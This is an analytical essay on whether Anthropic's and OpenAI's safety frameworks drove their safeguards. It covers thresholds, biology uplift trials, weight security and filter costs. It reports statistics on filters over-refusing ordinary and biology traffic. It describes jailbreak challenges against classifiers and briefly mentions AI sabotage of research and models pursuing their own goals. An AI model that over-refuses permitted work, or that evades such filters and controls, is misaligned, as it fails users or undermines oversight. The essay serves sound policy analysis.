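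Anthropic also made some of the requirements easier to meet. The 2023 version of ASL-3 security was supposed to ensure that even states could not steal the weights without significant expense. In the 2024 version, Anthropic left out state programmes that specifically target it, reasoning that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them. It narrowed the standard again in May 2025. Anthropic also relaxed the requirements for automated AI research. In October 2024, it expected that a model able to replace an entry-level researcher would need more than ASL-3 security. In March 2025, it settled on ASL-3 security plus a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

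Each of these changes brought the requirements closer to what Anthropic was already building. The changes are the best evidence in the texts that plans shaped the policy, and they concern the safeguards more than the thresholds. They do not show that the company would have built the same protections without a policy, because a company working hard to meet its own deadline, as in case B, might also lower the target when it learned how hard the work was.

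OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its revision focused on "the safeguards we expect will be needed" for more capable models. This doesn't show that OpenAI already planned to build them, because a company can expect to need something that it would not otherwise build, and OpenAI added that these safeguards would take a new level of planning and coordination. The requirements are better evidence of what it already planned. The security practices for High models include multi-factor authentication, limits on staff access and round-the-clock monitoring, and OpenAI aligned them with established standards for ordinary businesses. Mowshowitz thought the company should already have been doing most of this. He saw every precaution in the framework as good business sense, and found no sign that OpenAI was accepting any harm to its business for the sake of safety.

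Mowshowitz was judging what a sensible company would do, and he did not have OpenAI's schedules. But if he is right about the security practices, that part of the framework required little beyond what OpenAI would have done anyway out of commercial self-interest. The protections against misuse could cost more, since they may include blocking requests, banning accounts and checking customers' identities. But OpenAI presented these as examples and did not commit to any particular set. The framework requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Stein-Perlman pointed out that this doesn't specify how sure the company has to be.

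### Were the lines too high?

A threshold can be too high even if the company set it in good faith. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's first policy with the risks that other industries accept. It cited a survey of official limits on accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, which ranged from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The risks that regulators regard as broadly acceptable are generally a hundred times smaller than these limits.

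Anthropic had guessed that ASL-4 might begin when AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI would add about as much risk as already existed. One estimate they cited puts the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at about one in 100 per year, 100 times the most permissive limit in the survey. They tentatively suggested starting ASL-4 within the surveyed range and ASL-3 at one-hundredth of that risk, or at most one in a million per year.

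The comparison is a useful measure of how much more risk AI companies might tolerate than, say, chemical plants. But the worked example concerns ASL-4, which Anthropic had only sketched, and is much less informative about ASL-3, the level that carried real obligations. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million yearly risk from a new model, so a company would also have to rely on its own estimate. Anthropic gave a simpler reason for its 2024 biological threshold. Help for people with basic training could greatly increase the number of possible attackers, and the company saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

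OpenAI's critics worried most about thresholds that a model might reach only after it had become dangerous. Mowshowitz had already written in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the beta's Critical levels seemed too high, and the 2025 version raised one of them considerably. In the beta, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power needed for training. In the 2025 version, it must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (every four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and sustain that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations would pass before OpenAI could confirm that a model had met the second test. OpenAI intended the first test to give earlier warning.

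Stein-Perlman worried that AI could make human hackers far more effective long before it automated their work, but OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity emphasizes automation. The beta had the same gap, since it classed a large boost to human attackers as Medium. A cybersecurity threshold that triggered late would also delay safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, because cybersecurity was the only area in which a High rating clearly required them.

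The companies admitted that they were unsure where to set the thresholds. OpenAI called the levels in its beta framework "speculative", and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons. Anthropic kept its list of the specific abilities that would concern it confidential. OpenAI's published biological threshold is also unclear. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether a model reached High when it enabled one novice in 10,000 to make a weapon, or only when it enabled all of them. OpenAI could say a model had crossed the threshold at almost any point between the two without contradicting its own definition.

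## Why are safeguards applied before a crossing is confirmed?

No developer can test directly whether its model has crossed a biological threshold, because the test would mean helping an untrained person make a weapon. Developers instead measure stand-ins, such as knowledge of virology or the quality of a written plan. These can show fairly well that a model is harmless but are much worse at showing that it is dangerous. Most of the major activations since May 2025 have therefore been precautionary, meaning the company applied the required safeguards because it could not rule out a crossing, but had not confirmed one. Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI later did the same for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex.

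### Ruling a crossing out

A company starts with cheap tests, usually sets of difficult questions. If a model scores lower than virologists on virology questions, it is unlikely to bring a novice up to a virologist's level, and the company can say the model is below the threshold. In Collier's terms, this is a hoop test. A model that fails has almost certainly not crossed the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have.

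Companies could rely on such tests until recently, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay by a researcher who helped run a large randomised controlled trial (RCT) of AI help in the laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. On one virology test, human experts score about 22%. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 gave scores of 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran under ASL-3, and 40% for a model under the lighter ASL-2. Both beat the experts, so the test could no longer rule out danger for either model, and Anthropic reported the scores only to show the trend. Some other tests still separated its stronger models from its weaker ones. Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on each of four sets of questions about laboratory biology, while Claude Sonnet 4, an ASL-2 model, fell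 short on all of them.

The next step is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet. In Anthropic's trial, participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, 1.7 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for that model. It did not rule it out for Opus 4, although that model's ratio of 2.53 was also below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for this trial.

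Under its October 2024 rule, Anthropic had to argue that the model was safe. When that argument failed, it activated the safeguards without having to argue that the model was dangerous.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but it found those results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the work was finished.

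In February 2026, more than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. He expects AI companies to stay in this position for a long time. This supported his case for dropping the company's firmer commitments, since he argued that a pause would persuade nobody while the evidence was so unclear. But it was also an awkward admission, because the safeguards had taken so much of the company's effort.

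Anthropic's Risk Report gives three reasons why good test scores do little to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody knows how skilled a real attacker would be. Experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn in the lab and find hard to write down. And the company can test models only on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

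### A trial with 153 novices

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory study with eight people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that AI gave no visible advantage, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. This suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had thought, though the tasks were basic and the sample was too small to show much.

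The largest public trial came next. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, included Claude Opus 4, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content.

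Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and did not tell them which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

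Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

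The headline result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved far harder. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the outcome. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. It would therefore find nothing 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. By Fairfield and Charman's method, this gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of "no effect" over "doubled odds", which is as weak as the evidence from the on-time launch in the earlier example. Against a tripling of the odds, the ratio is about 3.5.

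METR reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Specialists and expert forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Even a clear result would have required further judgment, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold benefit from AI in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, but somebody would still have to decide whether a doubling amounts to "significant" help.

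This is almost certainly the trial that Anthropic supported. In September 2025, the company announced that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a study with the same basic design. Hong and colleagues list the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders, say that funders had no authority over the design, and thank four Anthropic employees. The dates fit less well, because Karnofsky called the results of Anthropic's trial "forthcoming" on 24 February 2026, six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper, but he may have written the passage earlier.

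The dates also support Anthropic's complaint that studies are slow. According to METR's essay, the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The paper appeared six months after the last session, when Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.6.

### Evidence since the trial

The results are very different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons. Novices with AI also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all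 the help the models could give. Hong and colleagues suspected the same of their participants, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A more practised attacker might get more help than either study measured.

The later human trials that Anthropic has described were small and done on paper. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic used five teams of three people for a biological scenario. For a chemical scenario, it compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, objects that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Active Site intends to repeat its laboratory trial, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to be public.

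### What the gap does to the dates

Suppose a company finishes a model in month 6 and can no longer rule out that it has crossed a threshold. The safeguards will be ready in month 12. Nobody will be able to confirm a crossing before month 20. What happens depends on the rule that the company follows, whatever its framework says:

| The company acts when | Launch | Activation | Months of unprotected use |
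|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot rule out a crossing | Month 12 | Month 12 | 0 |
| Its safeguards are ready | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 |
| It can confirm a crossing | Month 6 | Month 20 | 14 |

A company that waits until its safeguards are ready activates them in month 12, even though nobody chose the threshold to match that date. It only has to say in month 6 that it is still confident the model is below the threshold, and in month 12 that it no longer is. Both statements will sound reasonable because the evidence in between is ambiguous. A company's discretion in judging whether the model has crossed the threshold can therefore produce the coincidence that critics noticed, even if the company wrote the threshold in good faith.

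But a company that strictly follows the rule-out standard also activates its safeguards in month 12, after holding the model back in month 6. Whether the company acted when it first failed to rule out a crossing is therefore a better test than the date it activated its safeguards. Outsiders can sometimes check this against the test results published with earlier models. If a model released in month 6 had already passed the quick tests, and the company gave no other good reason for calling it safe, the finding in month 12 came late.

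The test can't distinguish between the two rules if the company had no model to launch between months 6 and 12, because it would have had nothing to hold back under either rule. A company that anticipated month 6 might also have built its safeguards by then, so it would launch on time and fully protected, as in case B. METR's essay recommends preparing this way because filters for dangerous biology probably take teams of engineers months to build.

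### Caution or convenience?

Precaution has drawbacks. In the example, a company that acts on doubt protects its model at least eight months earlier than it would if it waited for proof. Its filters will block some harmless scientific questions in the meantime, and the danger may turn out to be small. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the danger from novices using mid-2025 models could be small. A company that wanted to do nothing could have pointed out that nobody had shown its model to be dangerous. Activating safeguards anyway is some evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker evidence if the company had already finished the safeguards and spent most of the money.

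The standard also lets the company choose when to apply safeguards. They apply once the company is no longer confident that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, rather than once it determines that the model has, and the company makes both judgments. Even with numerical lines, the company keeps this discretion. Anthropic overrode its own line of 2.8 in the cautious direction, and it could have used the same judgment to override a worrying result. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

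Outsiders may never learn whether an activation came early or late, because a company has little reason to keep investigating once the safeguards are running. Anthropic has required ASL-3 for every model with general abilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's, and it saves its expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the results could still change what it does. In June 2026, it said that it may analyse a crossing in less detail if it already has the safeguards to keep risks low. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it means that the crossing may never be confirmed.

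### Doubt at the next threshold

Anthropic has treated doubt differently at its higher biological threshold. Since 2026 it has called the lower one CB-1, which is close to the old CBRN-3. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. It concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. If Anthropic had applied its CB-1 standard to CB-2, it would probably have treated the model as having crossed that threshold too.

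The doubt has grown since. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. WDBO, an American broadcaster, quoted the company as saying of its current models that "the evidence is no longer certain".

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay about the Mythos 5 decision, explains how such a judgment can be biased toward finding no crossing, even without bad faith. A company needs evidence covering nearly the whole path to a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic chose to add new filters for advanced biology to the public version of Mythos 5, but no trigger it had committed to beforehand required them.

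The company's interests can push in the same direction. Karnofsky has written that under the old policy he felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because a crossing would have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. The February 2026 rewrite removed that requirement before the company assessed Mythos 5, so the pressure should have been weaker by then.

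The essay proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on measurements such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how often they have to correct the model. The company would set these levels before it saw the results, and if a model crossed one, the company would have to strengthen its protections or justify not doing so. This would leave it much less freedom to choose when to strengthen them. But the approach would work only while the measurements stayed informative, and METR's essay notes that models seem to beat most new biology benchmarks within months. The company would therefore have to keep setting new levels, each time knowing roughly what its next model could do and which safeguards would be ready.

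## Did the ASL-3 trigger cause Anthropic's safeguards, or only record them?

Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It announced no delay, so we can't tell from the launch date alone whether the safeguards were coming anyway (case A) or the policy led staff to build them in time (case B). But Anthropic published many details about the activation, and Karnofsky has since described how the policy worked inside the company. The filters against biological weapons look like case B. Most of the security work is closer to case A, and Anthropic narrowed one part of the security requirement eight days before the launch.

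### How the safeguards came about

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy, which describes the ASL-3 protections |
| January 2025 | Its researchers publish Constitutional Classifiers, the filters at the centre of ASL-3 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 and warns that later models may need ASL-3 |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 of the policy narrows the security requirement |
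| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |

In 2023, almost anyone could get past a model's refusals with a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the ASL-3 commitment as a promise to solve this problem.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the company's solution, separate AI models that check the user's messages and the main model's answers and block any that look dangerous. To train these classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a model generate examples of each kind, then added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak tricks. The classifier that checks answers updates its score after each word fragment, so it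 can cut an answer off partway through.

The researchers invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

A month later, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but that its successors might soon not be. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next frontier model the stronger protections even if it had not established that they were needed. It therefore chose to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4 before it had finished testing the model.

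On launch day, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" ASL-3. It said it acted early because this let staff focus on "developing, testing, and refining these protections before we needed them." It also reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed the model did not need them.

The rule-out standard required Anthropic to activate ASL-3, because the company conceded that it had not yet cleared Opus 4, though it presented the activation as extra caution that its policy allowed. By May, Anthropic could either apply ASL-3 or hold the model back until it had finished the evaluation, which might not have cleared the model. Anthropic noted that these evaluations take longer as models get closer to the threshold. Preparing the safeguards early may well have prevented a delay, because it let Anthropic launch without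 waiting for the result.

### What Anthropic activated

The protections against misuse were deliberately narrow. They covered only CBRN weapons, and at first the real-time filters covered only biological ones. They were meant to stop people from getting long, detailed help with a weapons project, which Anthropic expected to take weeks or months and dozens of questions. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin, or jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was trying to block only those biological weapons that might cause something like a pandemic.

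Anthropic backed up the filters with slower, more accurate systems that checked conversations afterwards. It also had outside firms watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and offered a standing bounty of up to $26,000 to people who reported one. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the filters.

The policy required these measures to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which could mean many things. Anthropic took it to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely routes to harm. It considered stricter readings, such as blocking every route, but rejected them partly because they would be too burdensome for what they achieved. Under its reading, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most 10% to 20% of days.

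A requirement this flexible is easier to meet on time, but the filters were still hard to get past. In a later public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four answered all eight, each taking at least an estimated 33 hours. Anthropic warned that the filters it deployed were smaller models that might be less robust. On a stored set of earlier attacks, however, they blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the 2025 prototype.

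Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. An employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic described many of these controls as established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

Anthropic also began to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it considered more unusual. The weights are very large files, so a limit slows down anyone trying to copy them. Anthropic has not published its limits, but to use invented numbers, if the weights took up one terabyte and only one gigabyte an hour could leave unnoticed, a thief would need about six weeks. The version in place at launch was preliminary, and Anthropic expected to tighten the limits over time until a thief would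 have great difficulty getting the weights out before somebody noticed.

### What the filters cost

The prototype that withstood all those hours of attack refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers then listed many more kinds of harmless content, adjusted the cut-off scores and switched to a smaller model. Anthropic has published these figures for successive versions:

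| Version | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | No figure, but more than the next version |
| Improved version for chemical weapons, January 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 23.7% |
| Launch version, May 2025 | No figure; expected to affect "a narrow range of traffic" | "Moderate" |
| New design, January 2026 | 0.05% | 3.5%, on a different scale |

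The January 2025 version of the filters cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, and added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A similar version that covered the wider range of CBRN weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on how much the filters have to cover.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the newest design, in which a lightweight check on all traffic passes about 5.5% of it to a more thorough classifier. When Anthropic tested the design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it refused about one request in 2,000. Its 3.5% figure for computing is relative to the previous generation of filters, so it cannot be compared with the earlier 23.7%.

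Wrongful blocks affect biologists more than these averages show, because biologists routinely ask about topics close to biological weapons and most people never do. When Anthropic retrained its filters to stop newly discovered jailbreaks, wrongful blocks on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

The early costs are evidence about what Anthropic would have done without a policy. In early 2025, a company thinking only of its customers would have had little reason to pay almost a quarter more for computing, and to annoy its scientific users, for a protection most customers would never notice. It might have chosen a lighter filter, which Anthropic already had. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported for TIME that earlier Claude models had similar but weaker systems under ASL-2. Anthropic would therefore have used some kind of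 filter anyway, and the useful question is whether it would have adopted such a strong one without the policy.

### The change of 14 May

ASL-3 also requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights, including attempts by its own employees. A footnote defines which employees count, and its wording changed between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

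| | From 31 March 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that Anthropic must mitigate | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk", from people with no access to systems that process the weights |
| Insiders outside the requirement | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Anyone with lasting access to those systems, anyone who can request temporary access, and anyone compromised by a state |

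The new footnote defines "sophisticated insiders" by their access, regardless of skill, so an average engineer who can request an hour's access to the right system counts as one. Anthropic previously had to guard against nearly all of its staff, but after the change it no longer had to guard against the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog on the policy's last page. The biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so insider theft adds little to the risk. The threshold for automated AI research also requires ASL-3 security, but there Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, which generally wouldn't involve stolen weights.

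Critics noticed the change as soon as Anthropic announced the activation. They objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the requirement no longer covered, and that it could be a large share of the technical staff. They added that criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still had to keep out organised cybercrime groups, which is hard if a stolen login from an engineer with access is enough to take the weights. A thief might also want the weights for commercial reasons and then let them spread, which would give many people a model without safeguards.

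In a related argument, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* counts teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the corporate espionage teams that the policy still requires Anthropic to keep out. One reply from Anthropic's side was that the May change had put this threat out of scope, but that change concerned insiders and left corporate espionage teams on the policy's list of attackers.

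Anthropic's argument about biological weapons is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable on 31 March, when the company published the stricter wording. The changelog mentions no discovery about the threat in the six weeks between the two versions, but by the second, Anthropic would soon have to meet the requirement.

Under both versions, a company without full ASL-3 security had to find equally strong temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. It also had to stop training any model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 until the security was in place. Stopping would have been a serious setback for a company racing to build Opus 4's successors.

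No public evidence shows that Anthropic would have failed the March standard. It may have had adequate measures that it found too burdensome to maintain. But Karnofsky's account makes it more likely that Anthropic would have fallen short under some readings of the standard. He recalls that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security was meant to achieve. Some thought it should prevent even skilled technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data. The May amendment wrote the lower standard into the policy.

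The three-date model assumes that the required safeguards stay the same. If a company can weaken them, it can be ready sooner and launch on time in case C, where it would otherwise have had to delay. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here, but the timing makes it a serious possibility.

Another change also drew complaints. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on launch day, reported that the company had dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 first. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could change its policy at will, since the board has to approve any revision. Board approval is a real check, but it is internal to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 rewrite again requires security to cover insider threats.

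### What Karnofsky says the policy changed

Karnofsky claims that Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak without the RSP. One of his reasons is that researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifier filters "largely because the RSP created pressure to achieve robustness to jailbreaks."

After the research, by Karnofsky's account, the filters still had to work in a product, which involved people all over the company, many of whom had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve Claude and keep them running cheaply as the filters and systems changed. Someone had to answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Other companies that sell access to Claude had to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without a policy, some teams would have treated this work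 as important and others would not, and protection would have been weak because a gap in any one place can undo the rest.

Because of the policy, everyone knew that the company had publicly set this goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved, and Karnofsky advised teams on what ASL-3 required of them. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he has no doubt that the policy greatly increased that effort.

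He has mixed views on the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated their work on protecting the weights, and especially on limiting outgoing data. He considers the limits a fairly good bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it safer against all kinds of attack. On his account, the policy clearly changed what the security team did.

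### How good a witness is he?

Karnofsky saw the rollout of the filters directly. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main responsibility, and he worked on the report that justified the activation. His account is weaker evidence of why researchers started building the filters, because Sharma and colleagues had a tested prototype by January 2025, only a few months after he began advising the company closely.

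He also has a stake in the answer. He helped invent this kind of policy, and few people who had done so would conclude that it had made no difference. To argue for the 2026 rewrite, he also needed an example of a public goal getting results, and he used the filters.

He admits that the security work may have had the wrong priorities, and that he shares the blame for emphasising model weights. He also says Anthropic probably met the less demanding reading of its security standard without its most distinctive control. His claim of success for the other half of ASL-3 is more believable as a result, because someone who only wanted to praise the policy would have claimed success for both halves.

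### Does anything else support him?

The best evidence from the time is a note on the first page of the classifier paper, where Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they did the work "as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commitments". This was four months before the activation and more than a year before Karnofsky's account, when nobody needed to defend the policy's record. The note confirms that the people who built the filters connected them with the policy at the time. But a company with a safety policy tends to describe its safety research as part of that policy, so the note does not show that the research depended on it.

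Kaplan's remarks also date from the time. In May 2025, while Anthropic was still finalising its safeguards, he told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers", and said the company was trying to prepare in advance. Perrigo reports Anthropic's argument that the policy gives it an economic incentive to finish safeguards in time, because it could lose customers if it had to hold back a model. This matches case B almost exactly. The work also seems to have ended close to the launch, as one would expect if staff were working to a deadline. However, Kaplan is a co-founder of the company and a senior co-author of the classifier paper, so his remarks and the paper are not really independent evidence.

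Karnofsky explains the pressure differently from Kaplan. He thinks most of it came from everyone knowing that the goal was public and that the leadership supported it, so anyone who endangered it would meet resistance. He doubts that the old policy made people sacrifice everything else to its goals. If Kaplan is right, the trigger mattered because it might hold back a launch, and that threat produced much of the pressure. Karnofsky's explanation implies that a published target with a deadline might have achieved nearly as much without that threat. He had a reason to prefer this explanation in 2026, since the new policy relies on published targets. Both accounts say the framework had an effect, but only Kaplan's attributes much of it to the threshold.

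Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but left it under ASL-2, which also suggests that the policy mattered. If Anthropic had wanted the stronger filters for its reputation or to please customers, it would have had some reason to put them on both models. It put them only on the model that it could not clear under its policy. The comparison isn't decisive, because a company with no policy might also have saved expensive filters for its more dangerous model.

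Other developers also provide a rough comparison. One critic of the May amendment thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the biological threshold, and that their protections were much worse. He had no motive to flatter Anthropic, and if he was right, ordinary commercial pressure had not produced comparable safeguards elsewhere by May 2025. But OpenAI and Google also had frameworks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having one. The gap in protections could equally reflect differences in how the companies read their thresholds, or in how much their staff cared about biological weapons.

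That last possibility is the hardest to rule out. Anthropic's founders and many of its researchers were worried about dangerous AI before they wrote the policy. The same concern could have produced both the policy and the filters, just as von Stein suspected that governments which signed the monetary treaty were already inclined to comply. Karnofsky's description of the rollout is a partial answer. Concerned researchers could have built a classifier without a policy, but they could not by themselves have got the product, sales and partnership teams to accept it.

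The public record contains no internal schedule from before the policy, and no testimony from the engineers who had to put the filters into the product or from staff who thought the company would have done the same work anyway.

### Between case A and case B

The different parts of ASL-3 belong in different places.

| Part of ASL-3 | Closest case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filters against biological weapons | B | High early cost, the researchers' note of January 2025, and Karnofsky's account of the rollout |
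| Standard security controls | Mostly A | Established practice elsewhere, and useful for protecting any valuable company |
| Limits on outgoing data | B | An unusual control, which Karnofsky attributes to the policy |
| Protection against insiders with access to the weights | Neither | Anthropic removed the requirement before the launch |

For the filters, case B passes the hoop test because Anthropic had no adequate defence against universal jailbreaks when it published the policy and did much of the work afterwards, but there is no smoking-gun evidence for it. The trigger's effect is easier to see in the filters' strength than in their timing. Anthropic would probably have put some filter on Opus 4 without the trigger, but outsiders can't tell whether one this strong would have arrived six months later, two years later or never.

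Most of the security work would probably have happened without the policy, but later. Anthropic notes that it discussed two-person approval for access to weights in July 2023, two months before its first policy. At launch, 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10% that the policy called for. Anthropic may have hired to meet the target, or set the target with its hiring plans in mind. With more than $2 billion in annual revenue and a product that rivals would like to copy, it had good commercial reasons to do much of this anyway.

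The threshold mattered mainly because it prompted Anthropic to prepare safeguards before any model reached it. This effect was probably substantial for the filters. Anthropic committed to ASL-3 in the spring, while it was still unsure what Opus 4 could do, so by launch day the test results could only confirm that decision. It is much less clear whether Anthropic would have kept to the trigger if the safeguards had been late, because it changed the one requirement it may have been about to miss.

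## Why did OpenAI and Google act on thresholds they had not confirmed?

OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and those for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, without having established that either model needed them. Each time, the company had warned weeks earlier that its models were close to the threshold, and it launched the model with most of the safeguards running. This record is consistent with either early preparation or a late declaration, so the most useful evidence comes from the models that OpenAI released just before each activation and judged to be below the threshold.

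### Biology: ChatGPT agent and o3

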